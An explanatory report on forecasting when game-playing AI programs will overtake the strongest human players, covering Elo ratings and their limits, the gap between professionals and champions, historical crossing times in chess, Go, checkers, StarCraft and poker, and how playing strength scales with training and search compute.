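# Forecasting when game-playing AI will surpass the strongest human professionals

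## The question and how playing strength is measured

Computer programs have overtaken the best human players in one strategy game after another. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016. Each match followed a period in which programs could win games against some professionals but not regularly against the best ones. That period lasted months in Go and years in chess. Forecasting when a program will overtake the strongest human mostly means estimating how long the period will last in a game where it has already begun.

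The same record of results supports opposite forecasts. Suppose a program has beaten some professionals and lost to others. One observer notes that it was losing to amateurs a year ago and expects it to beat the champion within months. Another notes that it still loses to players well outside the world's top ten and expects that to continue for years. They agree about the results so far but disagree about how far the champion stands above those professionals, how fast the program is improving, and whether the improvement will last long enough to close the gap.

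International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* describes a public disagreement of this kind over the team video game League of Legends. In November 2025 Elon Musk expressed confidence that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, could beat the best human team. A month later Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, the star of that team, said he believed the humans would win. Under the proposed terms, the model would watch the game through a camera pointed at a monitor and would react and click no faster than a professional. By April 2026 nobody had set a date for the match. A forecast has to state terms like these, because a program that reads the game's data directly and clicks at any speed might win a match that a program restricted in these ways would lose.

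### What "beating the humans" can mean

A program *beats a professional* when it wins a game or a match against a full-time player, which a clearly weaker program can sometimes do. It is *near professional level* when it wins some even games (games with no head start for either side) against full-time professionals but is not the favourite against the strongest of them. It *surpasses* the strongest human when it would score more than 50% against that person, on average over many even games under agreed conditions. It *dominates* when that average reaches 90%.

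The word "superhuman" covers both of the last two. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online game of armies and territory in which each player sees only part of the map. It won 189 of 256 games (74%) against the player whom the community regards as the best of all time, and 32 of 50 (64%) against the other top human. These results are enough to say that it surpasses both players, though only just in the shorter series, but they are well short of domination. Its advantage is much smaller than that of a modern chess engine, against which a grandmaster has no real hope.

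Headlines can also make humans look stronger than they are. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game series 2–1 against KataGo, the strongest Go program. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, did not mention a handicap. Shin had started each game with two extra stones, a lead worth roughly 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Even with that help he would not claim that he could beat KataGo consistently, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The series gives some indication of the size of the gap in Go, but no evidence that humans have closed it.

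Exploits, which are repeatable ways to beat an otherwise stronger system, blur the boundary further. *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate stage for systems that win normal games against top players but lose to people who have learned their weaknesses. Its example is a StarCraft II program that had beaten a leading professional in a best-of-five. One commenter proposes reporting two players instead of one: the highest-ranked player the program beats more than 40% of the time, and the lowest-ranked player who beats it more than 60% of the time. If the second ranks far below the first, the program probably has an exploitable weakness.

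### The Elo scale

Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess still uses, and AI researchers borrowed it. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. If the stronger player leads by d points, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. An expected score of 64% could therefore mean 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or 28 wins and 72 draws. A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of E = 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)) ≈ 1/1.316, or about 76%.

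| Lead d | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.562 | 64% |
| 200 | 0.316 | 76% |
| 300 | 0.178 | 85% |
| 382 | 0.111 | 90% |
| 400 | 0.100 | 91% |

The row at 382 comes from solving the formula for the lead that gives a score of nine in ten. That score means odds of 9 to 1, and 400 × log₁₀(9) is just under 382, so domination needs a lead of about 380 points. The conversion table used by the international chess federation, FIDE, follows a slightly different curve and gives 366 points for the same score (FIDE, 2023). The Generals.io program's 74% corresponds to a lead of about 180 points under the formula, and its 64% to about 100.

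Predicted results depend only on the differences between players' ratings, so adding a thousand points to every rating would change no prediction. FIDE's regulations describe the scale as "arbitrary". Chess players still associate certain ratings with rough levels of skill, which *Learning to Play* (2026) summarizes as about 800 for a beginner, 1600 for a mid-level player and 2400 for a professional.

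Ratings change after each game by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant. FIDE sets K at 10 for players who have reached 2400. Such a player gains 2.4 points for beating someone rated 200 points lower and drops 7.6 for losing. Straka and colleagues estimate that a rating reflects about the last 400/K games, or 40 games at K = 10. Such a rating works well for a human whose strength changes slowly, but it understates the strength of a program that improves every week.

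### How a program gets its strength

Many of the strongest game programs learn by *self-play*. The program plays against copies of itself, sometimes for millions of games, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices that led to wins. It needs no human games to copy and always has an opponent of its own strength.

*Search* means examining possible sequences of moves and replies before choosing a move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combines search with self-play. A neural network suggests promising moves, and searching ahead from them finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then trains on games played with the search, which improves its suggestions and therefore the next round of search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes how repeating this process takes a network from random play to superhuman play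 with no further human input.

*Training compute* is the arithmetic used to teach a system before it plays, and *test-time compute* is the arithmetic used to choose moves during a game. The Generals.io program trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It needs little test-time compute, and a laptop kept up with the game's pace of one action every half-second. KataGo uses far more test-time compute, and Korea JoongAng Daily reports that it can evaluate 26,000 variations in 20 seconds.

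The amount of search can determine whether a program beats only some professionals or surpasses them all. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) places one KataGo network, playing without search, at about 2738 on a public rating list of human Go players, the level of a weak professional. With 512 simulated continuations per move, the same network rates about 4500, more than 600 points above the top human. A claim that a program plays at professional level is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much search the program uses.

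### Why the numbers do not share one scale

The researchers calculated that figure of 4500 rather than measuring it in games against people. In games among programs, the network with search was 1762 points stronger than the bare network, and they added this lead to 2738, "assuming Elo transitivity". The sum is right only if a point gained against other programs is equal to a point gained against humans.

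Published ratings come from three kinds of source, and the assumption can fail between any two of them. Self-play ratings come from games among versions of a program, and researchers choose where to put zero. Jones sets perfect play at the board game Hex to zero. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), Plomecka, Yan and colleagues rate language models at ten games and set the weakest model to zero. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) gives 1000 to a "very hard" reference opponent in StarCraft II, while in *Impartial Games* (2022) every newly trained agent starts at 1000. A rating of 1500 in one of these works therefore can't be compared with 1500 in another.

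Correcting for different zero points is easy, but it isn't enough, because the choice of opponents also changes the gaps between ratings. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of unchanged agents varied significantly when other agents joined or left the pool. Even adding near-copies of one agent can distort the ratings.

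Public ranking ladders, where anyone can play, use different rating formulas. Of the three gaming sites that Plomecka and colleagues list, Lichess uses Glicko-2, Board Game Arena uses a modified Elo, and Yucata uses TrueSkill. The Generals.io ladder displays a cautious lower estimate of each player's skill, which rises as games accumulate even if the player gets no better. Straka and colleagues therefore collected all 173,776 ranked games from a two-month window and computed Elo ratings from them. With K set to 10, their program led the next player by 154 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 71%. The head-to-head results of 74% and 64% fall on either side of that figure, which supports the rating, and few ladder ratings are checked this way.

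Human tournaments are a third setting. For a game involving a player rated 2400 or more to count, FIDE requires at least two hours of thinking time per player (over a game of 60 moves), and a program's lead at that pace may differ from its lead in quick online games. The human rating scale also changes over time. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) explains that actual results had drifted away from the federation's table of expected scores, and that in March 2024 it raised ratings below 2000 to bring the two back together. A player rated 1500 moved up to 1700, while ratings of 2000 and above did not change, so a 1500 rating from 2023 indicates a different strength from a 1500 rating from 2025.

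Developers who don't join these scales tend to overestimate their engines' strength. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examined 34 chess engines written by AI coding agents, 15 of which came with a script for estimating their own Elo. Eleven of the 15 estimates were 200 to 1,100 points too high. The other four were within 150 points of an outside measurement, and two of those were based on at least 100 games at each of several calibrated opponent levels. An engine overrated by 200 points would score only about 25% against an opponent that its estimate rates as its equal.

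### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Elo assumes that rating gaps add up, so if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200. This assumption fails when players beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A scores 70% against B, B scores 70% against C, and C scores 70% against A. If all three meet equally often, each scores 50% overall, so Elo gives them identical ratings and predicts an even score in every pairing, though the true split is 70–30. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) states that Elo has "no predictive power" in such games.

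Uneven schedules make this problem worse. If A never plays C, A's 70% score against B becomes a lead of 147 points, and so does B's 70% score against C. The ratings then put A 294 points above C and predict that A will score 84% against C, when A would actually score 30%. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that, in general, the ratings still settle on definite values, but these depend on how often each pair plays. A program that has played many professionals but never the champion has the same gap in its schedule as A, so its rating may overstate its chances against the champion.

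Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, show that Elo can put two players in the wrong order even without a cycle, when every result is consistent with a simple ranking. For example, a champion might score 55% against both a program and a third player, while the program scores 95% against the third player. In a balanced round robin, the champion averages 55% and the program 70%, so Elo ranks the program first. The program would appear to have overtaken the champion even though it scores only 45% against them.

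How well a rating earned against professionals predicts an AI's results against the champion depends on the game. Bertrand and colleagues describe chess, shogi and Go as mostly transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C) and StarCraft II as having cyclic parts, though *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of transitivity among Go programs and in human chess as well. In mostly transitive games, such a rating is a fair guide. In a game like StarCraft II, the AI has to play the champion to establish which of them is stronger.

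### Why to extrapolate Elo and not win rate

Despite these faults, Elo is much better than the percentage of games won for fitting a trend line. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains why using a quantity that underlies both measures. It is as if each player held lottery tickets in proportion to their strength and a single draw decided the game. The win rate is the player's share of the tickets, which can never pass 100%. Elo is the logarithm of the number of tickets, so each doubling adds about 120 points, and it can keep rising as long as the player improves. In several board games, Elo has also risen roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so fitting a straight line to it is reasonable.

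If a program starts 600 Elo points below the champion and gains 100 points every quarter, its expected scores against the champion in the first three quarters are 3%, 5% and 9%. Extending the trend in scores, at three percentage points a quarter, predicts an even match more than thirteen quarters after the third. Extending the trend in Elo predicts one four quarters after the third, which is correct if the gains hold steady. At leads of 400, 500 and 600 points, the expected scores are 91%, 95% and 97%, so the program seems to have stalled even though it is improving as fast as before.

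Elo also cannot measure the gap between two players when one wins every game. The formula makes the gap infinite, and FIDE sets it at 800 points for a score of zero or 100%. *AlphaStar Unplugged* recommends adding new opponents in that situation. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports a similar problem at Connect Four, where ratings based only on games against a perfect solver were unreliable for agents far below it. To fix this, the study added deliberately weakened versions of the solver across the whole range of strength. Likewise, if a program loses twenty straight games to the human champion, the gap can be estimated from mixed results against professionals ranked between the two.

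## The distance from professional to champion, and the room above the champion

A program that wins some games against professionals has already come most of the way from random play to the top, so one might expect the rest to go quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the best-known argument for this in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. He places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a long scale of intelligence, with mice and chimpanzees below them and a great deal of room above, whereas people tend to picture the two at opposite ends. He argues that all human brains share one design, so the differences between people are minor adjustments.

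Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) describes a timetable in which an AI that reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and of Einstein a day later. Applied to a game, the argument is that human ability spans a narrow range, so a program near professional level is almost at the top of it, and whatever drove its progress so far will soon take it past the best players.

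The argument assumes that if two brains are similar, one can't be much harder to build than the other. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about AI progress, rejects that assumption in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* and gives its reasons in *The range of human intelligence*. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design. People carry different loads of slightly harmful mutations, so two brains of the same design can perform very differently, and the difference is little evidence of how hard the better one would be to build. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to cross the human range.

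### Decades to cross the whole human range

The record in games also suggests that AI takes decades to cross the range of human skill. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman. In 1957, a program played at about 800 Elo. In 2006, the engine Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings, passing the highest human rating at the time, Garry Kasparov's 2851. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years, from some point before 1987 to 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives about 38 years for English draughts (checkers).

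The starting dates are uncertain. The 800 comes from a diagram in a 1999 book that cites no source for it, and the early Go ratings are informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go wiki. But even if the dates are off by five or ten years, each crossing would still have taken decades.

These figures are a poor guide to the time from professional to champion, though, because they start at beginner level. Slate Star Codex suggests that the worst human chess players may play almost as badly as anyone can, so a program enters the human range nearly as soon as it can play at all. The 1957 program was probably the first to play complete games of chess, and it already matched a beginner. The 49 years therefore cover almost the whole history of computer chess up to 2006, including the long climb from novice to strong amateur, which a program that beats some professionals has already made.

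AI Impacts estimates that AI systems took two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level on the quiz show Jeopardy to beating the best player. It guesses that crossing the whole human range took a decade or more.

### How wide the top slice is

Ratings directly measure the gap between a professional and the champion. Go Ratings, a website that rates professional Go players from their results, lists one professional at 3414 on 11 May 2024, the day of a loss to Shin Jin-seo, who was rated 3863, a gap of 449 points. Another professional was rated 3245 when losing to Shin, who was rated 3877, in May 2023, a gap of 632. For chess, the usual rough figure for a professional is 2400, though AI Impacts uses 2200. The highest rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from May 2014, so the gap today is no wider than the one in the table.

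| Game | Professional | Top player | Gap | Professional's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 2024 | 3414 | 3863 | 449 | 7% |
| Go, 2023 | 3245 | 3877 | 632 | 3% |
| Chess, professional at 2400 | 2400 | 2882 | 482 | 6% |
| Chess, professional at 2200 | 2200 | 2882 | 682 | 2% |

In both games, an ordinary professional is about 450 to 700 points below the champion and would score between 2% and 7% against them. In chess, 482 points is a little under a quarter of the range from 800 to 2882.

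Wins over famous players are weak evidence that a program has closed this gap. Within about two months of losing to Shin, the professional rated 3414 beat Park Junghwan (3669) and Byun Sangil (3601). The formula gives such a player a 19% chance against Park and a 25% chance against Byun, so we should expect a few wins like these over a season of games against top players. A program with the same results might still have 449 points to gain.

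The gap between the champion and other top professionals can be large. In 2024, Shin was rated 194 points above Park, one of the best players in the world, so Park would expect to score about 25% against him. If the champion is this far ahead, a program can match the other top players and still be a clear underdog against the champion.

Chess engines gained about 2,100 points in those 49 years, or 43 a year. At that pace, gaining 482 points would take eleven years and gaining 194 would take four and a half. AlphaGo covered a comparable distance in months. The two gaps are similar in size, so the difference in crossing time comes mostly from how fast the programs improved.

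The gap between experts and top performers is also wide outside games. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a 2026 post, uses technical and scientific tests to put people and AI models on one scale. The average human scores 0.55, a domain expert 2.54 and a top performer 4.53, so the gap between expert and top performer is as large as the gap between average person and expert. The human data behind these scores are sparse, so they are only a loose check on the evidence from games.

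### Which event counts as the crossing

The length of a crossing also depends on which event counts as its end. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts doesn't count that match as the end of the chess crossing, because winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. Ending the crossing with Rybka in 2006 instead adds nine years, nearly as long as the eleven years the top slice would take at the average pace.

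The StarCraft estimate is more ambiguous. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years for AI to go from beginner to "high professional" level. Its table gives the same 21 years, also ending in 2018, for going from beginner to "superhuman", which would mean that going from professional to superhuman took no time. Both figures rest on the 5–0 win of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program, over Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 championship standings. Korzekwa writes that the result doesn't show AlphaStar to be the stronger player in general, and that the comparison changes if the program may issue commands faster than a human can. The evidence therefore supports only "high professional". The 21 years also begin with the original StarCraft and end with its sequel, a different game.

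A definition of superhuman play can also be too strict. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a survey posted online, counts 18 years from "better than average" to superhuman in limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It ends the count at Cepheus, a 2015 program it describes as unbeatable. But the University of Alberta's earlier program Polaris had already beaten a team of six professionals after narrowly losing to two others. A program can surpass people without playing perfectly, so 18 years overstates the time it took.

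### When even a perfect player cannot dominate

How far a program can rise above the champion depends on the game. Suppose that a share q of games ends in a draw, or goes to either side by luck, however well the program plays. The program gets half the points from those games on average and at most all the points from the rest, so

highest possible expected score = 1 − q/2

Putting that score into the Elo formula gives the largest lead a perfect player can have, which is 400 × log₁₀((2 − q)/q).

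| Share of games beyond the program's control (q) | Highest expected score | Largest Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 382 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |

A program can dominate, meaning score at least 90%, only if no more than a fifth of the games have outcomes it can't control. Where the share is higher, its rating levels off just above the best human's, however much it trains.

Checkers is the clearest case of draws making it hard to tell who is stronger. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) report in *Checkers Is Solved* that Marion Tinsley, the game's greatest player, lost three games between 1950 and 1991. Their program, Chinook, narrowly lost a title match to him in 1992. The first six games of the 1994 rematch were all draws, and then Tinsley withdrew because of illness and died eight months later. AI Impacts dates superhuman checkers to that match, but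 the score was even, and Schaeffer and colleagues write that the unfinished match left open who was better. They do describe Chinook as much stronger than every living player by 1996.

Since 1989, before either match with Tinsley, the team had also been trying to find the result of the game when neither side makes a mistake. Working backwards from finished games, they computed the outcome of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces on the board. A second search worked forwards from the starting position until the lines needed for the proof reached positions with known outcomes. The proof, completed in 2007, showed that perfect play leads to a draw, and it contains a strategy that never loses with either colour. Schaeffer told Discover, in *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, that no living person could win a game against the full program, though someone who played perfectly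 could still draw.

A program that never errs might therefore draw nearly every game against an opponent as accurate as Tinsley and lead by only a few dozen Elo points. It could score higher by choosing, among safe moves, the ones that people most often answer wrongly, though the proof doesn't require it to do so. Its score could also rise if the match rules made drawing harder. Tournaments already pick the first three moves at random, because players consider the standard opening position boring.

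A game that is a draw with perfect play can still leave a lot of room above the human champion if people play far from perfectly. Chess may well be such a game. The best engine had reached a rating of 3558 by July 2020, 676 points above Carlsen's record rating, although the two ratings come from different pools of players. AI Impacts knows of no upper limit.

Luck limits the advantage a poker player can gain from skill. In a single hand the cards matter far more than the players, so even a perfect player wins only slightly more than a fair share, and skill shows over many hands. When Carnegie Mellon's program GS1 played limit hold'em against people in 2006, it lost an average of 0.02 bets per hand. Assuming winnings have a standard deviation of 5 bets per hand, a player with an edge of 0.02 bets per hand would be ahead after 1,000 hands only about 55% of the time, and would need roughly 100,000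 hands to be ahead 90% of the time. Whether a poker program "dominates" therefore depends partly on the length of the match.

This also makes it hard to see who is ahead when two players are close. In 2015 the program Claudico played professionals at no-limit hold'em, where players may bet any amount they have and the luck of the deal decides most hands. The humans finished with more chips, but by a margin small enough to be a statistical tie. In 2017 its successor, Libratus, beat four professionals by a wide margin, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* recounts. Poker programs therefore went from level with professionals to clearly ahead of them in about two years.

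### How much room there is above the best Go player

The top Go programs would nearly always beat the best human without a handicap, so such games can't measure how much stronger the programs are. Players instead look for the number of extra stones the human needs for results to become even. Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 win over KataGo in July 2026 is therefore informative, even though he began each game with two stones and a lead of about 18 points.

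Before the series, Shin said that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and that three stones would favour him (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). By his own account, he had never beaten an AI of similar strength in practice, even with two stones (International Business Times, *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*). The Korea Herald reports that earlier professionals had lost unofficial games to KataGo with two, three and in some cases four stones.

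KataGo gained points on Shin in all three games. In the first, it opened with an unusual move that by Shin's estimate cost it about a point but made a month of his preparation useless. He resigned when he was 28.8 points behind, a swing of about 47 points from the start. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points, after KataGo recovered about 14, and the third by 11.5, after it recovered about 7. The broadcast software had put his chances at 99% at the start of a game. That might be right for a player who made as few mistakes as the software, but a human can lose the whole starting lead, as Shin did in the first game.

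The results suggest that an even handicap for Shin is about two or three stones, much less than the six that some analysts thought necessary. Three games are too few to narrow the estimate further, since a player with only a 30% chance in each game would still win at least two of three 22% of the time. KataGo would probably also have been stronger with more time. It had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours and then 30 seconds a move, according to the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo is not perfect either, so the distance between the best human and the best possible play is at least two or three stones.

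Shin's success owed much to AI. In the second game he followed one of the long opening sequences that have spread since AlphaGo, playing more than 50 moves without an error, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. That settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a professional of the highest rank, told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, humans would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap. If he is right, the best players have improved by at least a stone. Something similar probably happened in chess, where AI Impacts thinks the record human rating is higher than it would have been without engines to learn from.

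Ratings only compare players with one another, so they would not show an improvement shared by the whole profession. Shin's rating was almost the same in May 2024 as a year earlier. The champion's strength therefore changes, but slowly. Over the same ten years the programs improved more than the people did, widening the gap. Professionals learn most from a program that is already better than they are and that they can use every day. Before a program surpasses the champion, a forecaster can usually treat the champion's strength as fixed, unless professionals are already training with the program that is about to challenge them.

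## How playing strength grows with computation

An ordinary professional in chess or Go is roughly 450 to 700 Elo points below the champion. Developers whose program has reached that level usually try to close the gap by adding computation. In most of the games researchers have studied, multiplying the computation by a fixed factor adds about the same number of points each time, at least over part of the range. Forecasters can use the number of points gained per doubling or tenfold increase to estimate how much computation a program needs. That number varies a lot between games, and a gap that takes four times the computation to close in one game can take more than twenty times in another.

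### Two hundred programs for Hex

The clearest measurements come from Jones, who used the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The board can be any size, so experimenters can make the game harder without changing its rules.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and the training runs varied in length. Jones saved copies during training, which produced 2,800 players. Each pair of players on the same board size played 1,024 games, about 700 million in total, and Jones calculated Elo ratings from the results, setting perfect play at zero. The best networks broke even with MoHex, an older program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

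For each amount of training compute, Jones then picked the strongest player that had used no more than that amount. Jones calls the line through these results the compute frontier. It starts flat, because a network with too little training plays at random. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and flattens again at perfect play. In the rising section, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling, so a network with twice its opponent's training compute scores about 70%.

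On a bigger board, the rating starts to rise at a higher level of compute but then rises at the same rate. Each extra row lowers the rating by about 430 points for the same compute. The fitted slope is 510 points per tenfold increase in compute, so recovering those points takes 10^(430/510) ≈ 7 times the compute. Perfect play therefore takes about seven times as much compute with each extra row.

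Jones also tested whether small experiments predict larger ones by fitting the frontier to the smallest boards and using it to predict results on larger boards. The error shrank exponentially as the fit included more small boards. A developer might likewise measure the slope on a reduced version of a game, where training takes little computation. Jones saw no sudden jumps, which might have appeared if networks learned something important at a certain size, but acknowledged that other games could differ.

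### Why a flat run does not show a flat method

Each of Jones's training runs follows an S-shaped curve from random play to a plateau, which for a small network can be far below perfect play. A larger network needs more arithmetic per position, so it gets through fewer games with the same compute and starts improving later, but it can level off higher. The frontier, meaning the best result across all runs, keeps rising as individual runs level off.

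A forecaster who follows a single program can't tell whether its method is near its limit or its network is too small for the amount of training. Suppose a program gains 100 points a month for three months, then 40, then 10. Either cause could produce these figures, and if the network is too small, one four times as large, trained from scratch, might overtake it. To tell the two cases apart, the forecaster needs the best results from at least two sizes of network, or from two generations of the program. If the larger network stops at the same rating, the method itself may be near its limit.

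In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros studied the best network size for AlphaZero on two small board games, Connect Four and Pentago. They found that a larger network starts to make better use of the compute long before a smaller network stops improving. The best network size grew as compute to the power 0.62, so ten times the compute calls for a network about four times as large.

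AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind programs that learned Go from self-play alone, had much smaller networks than this rule recommends. Both barely improved in the last part of their training. If the rule carries over to Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind could have reached higher ratings in the same training time with networks up to a hundred times larger. It may not carry over, since those games are far bigger and DeepMind used a different type of network. Still, the lack of late improvement may reflect the size of the networks more than the limits of self-play.

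### Rates in other games

Neumann and Gros also measured how strength grows with training compute. They rated 1,326 AI players in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago, and repeated every training run six times to see how much luck mattered. In both games, the best ratings again rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until the programs played almost perfectly.

A straight line of this kind gives a simple formula for the result of a game. If player A has training compute C_A and player B has C_B, and both use networks of the best size for their compute, A's expected score is

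E = 1 / (1 + (C_B / C_A)^α)

The exponent α is the number of Elo points gained per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. Neumann and Gros found α = 0.55 in both games, or 220 points per tenfold increase, and estimate about 1.3 for Jones's Hex results. A player with ten times its opponent's compute would score 95% at Hex but only 78% at Connect Four.

Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. It may come from the games themselves or from the networks, since Jones increased both the number of layers and their width while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. Either way, a forecaster can't apply the rate from one game to another. A third game, simulated football, also seems to have a low rate. Neumann and Gros read an earlier study of it as showing that strength grew with the amount of training data at an exponent of roughly 0.5.

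These studies mostly described existing results. A better test is to fit a line, train a much larger program and see whether the line predicted its strength. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, did this with two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Single-player games have no opponents from which to calculate an Elo rating, so the researchers simulated a tournament. All the programs played the same 1,024 versions of the game, and in each pair of programs, the one with the higher score on a version counted as the winner.

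Zheng and colleagues found that Elo ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in training compute in Starpilot and by 224 in Craftax. They fitted these trends over a hundredfold range of compute, then tested them on larger runs. At ten times the compute of the largest run in the fit, the predicted win rates were off by about 6 percentage points. At a hundred times, both programs were about 80 Elo points weaker than predicted, and the win rates were off by about 11 percentage points. Predictions from raw game scores were much worse.

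The researchers got these results by predicting the best network size and training settings for each budget, so a developer who only runs an existing program for longer would probably gain less strength than the line shows. Their estimate of the best size was 3% too high in Craftax and 31% too high in Starpilot, but these errors reduced strength only slightly.

### Searching more instead of training more

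Developers can also use more compute during the match. On the 9×9 Hex board, Jones varied how many continuations each network examined before moving, and found that a network with ten times the training compute needs about a fifteenth of the test-time compute to play equally well. If the tenfold increase in training is worth 500 points, a fifteenfold increase in search is worth the same, or about 425 points per tenfold increase in search.

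Jones expected search to take much less computation than training and was surprised by how similar they were. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might meet. A program is trained once but has to search on every move.

KataGo's weak-professional network gained 1,762 points from searching 512 continuations per move, an average of about 196 per doubling. If a program matches professionals while using little search, its developers may therefore gain several hundred points simply by giving it more hardware for the match.

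For any one trained Hex network, the gain from search follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. Time limits also restrict search. Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four networks of different sizes the same compute per move. Larger networks played better up to a point, but beyond it they fell short of the trend because they could examine so few continuations. In a game that demands a reply within a fraction of a second, a program has little time to search, so most of the improvement has to come from training. OpenAI took that route with OpenAI Five, its program for the real-time team game Dota 2.

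### Depth and speed in chess

Chess researchers measured the value of search long before programs learned by self-play. In 1982 Ken Thompson matched his machine Belle, then the world computer chess champion, against copies that looked one ply (a single move by one side) further ahead. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists this experiment and its successors. Belle gained an average of 246 rating points per extra ply, and 217 in a larger experiment a year later. If an extra ply takes about 5.5 times the work, a common assumption at the time, 246 points per ply amounts to 100 points per doubling of speed. Later experiments measured the gain from doubling more directly. The program TechMate gained 156 points per doubling of thinking time in 1988, and Zugzwang gained 109 per doubling of speed in 1994.

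Almost everyone expected the gains to shrink as programs searched deeper, but Thompson's first experiment found no such decline. Heinz argued that the experiments were too small to detect one. Thompson's matches had 20 games each, and a player who scores 15 out of 20 has an estimated lead of 191 points, with a 95% range of about 40 to 480. That is too imprecise to detect a decline from 200 points to 150, and Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

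He then had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 14,650 games against itself, with one side searching a ply deeper.

| Search depths | Deeper side's score | Elo gain from the extra ply | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 71% | 159 | 31% |
| 7 against 6 | 73% | 169 | 36% |
| 8 against 7 | 69% | 137 | 40% |
| 9 against 8 | 66% | 118 | 45% |
| 10 against 9 | 66% | 112 | 48% |
| 11 against 10 | 64% | 101 | 51% |
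| 12 against 11 | 62% | 84 | 52% |

After depth 7, each further increase in search depth gave a smaller gain than the last, until the gain was half its peak. The deeper side lost about 11% of its games throughout, but its wins fell from 56% to 36% as draws increased. Both sides had become good enough to draw positions that a weaker player would lose.

Gains from deeper search also shrink in games other than chess. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) note in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that extra depth had already brought diminishing gains in Othello and checkers when an extra ply in chess still seemed to be worth a steady 80% score. Guid and Bratko (2007) compared three chess programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that how quickly the gains shrink depends on how well a program judges positions and how favourable the positions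 are.

A ply is a poor unit for comparing programs because newer ones skip more of the unpromising moves, so each extra ply takes them less computation. *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the project that develops Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, includes the number of positions that each version examined from the starting position. Stockfish 17 examined about ten times as many positions at depth 30 as at depth 20, or about 1.26 times as many for each extra ply. Points gained per doubling of computation are easier to compare. An older version of Stockfish gained 218 points from eight times the thinking time, or about 73 per doubling.

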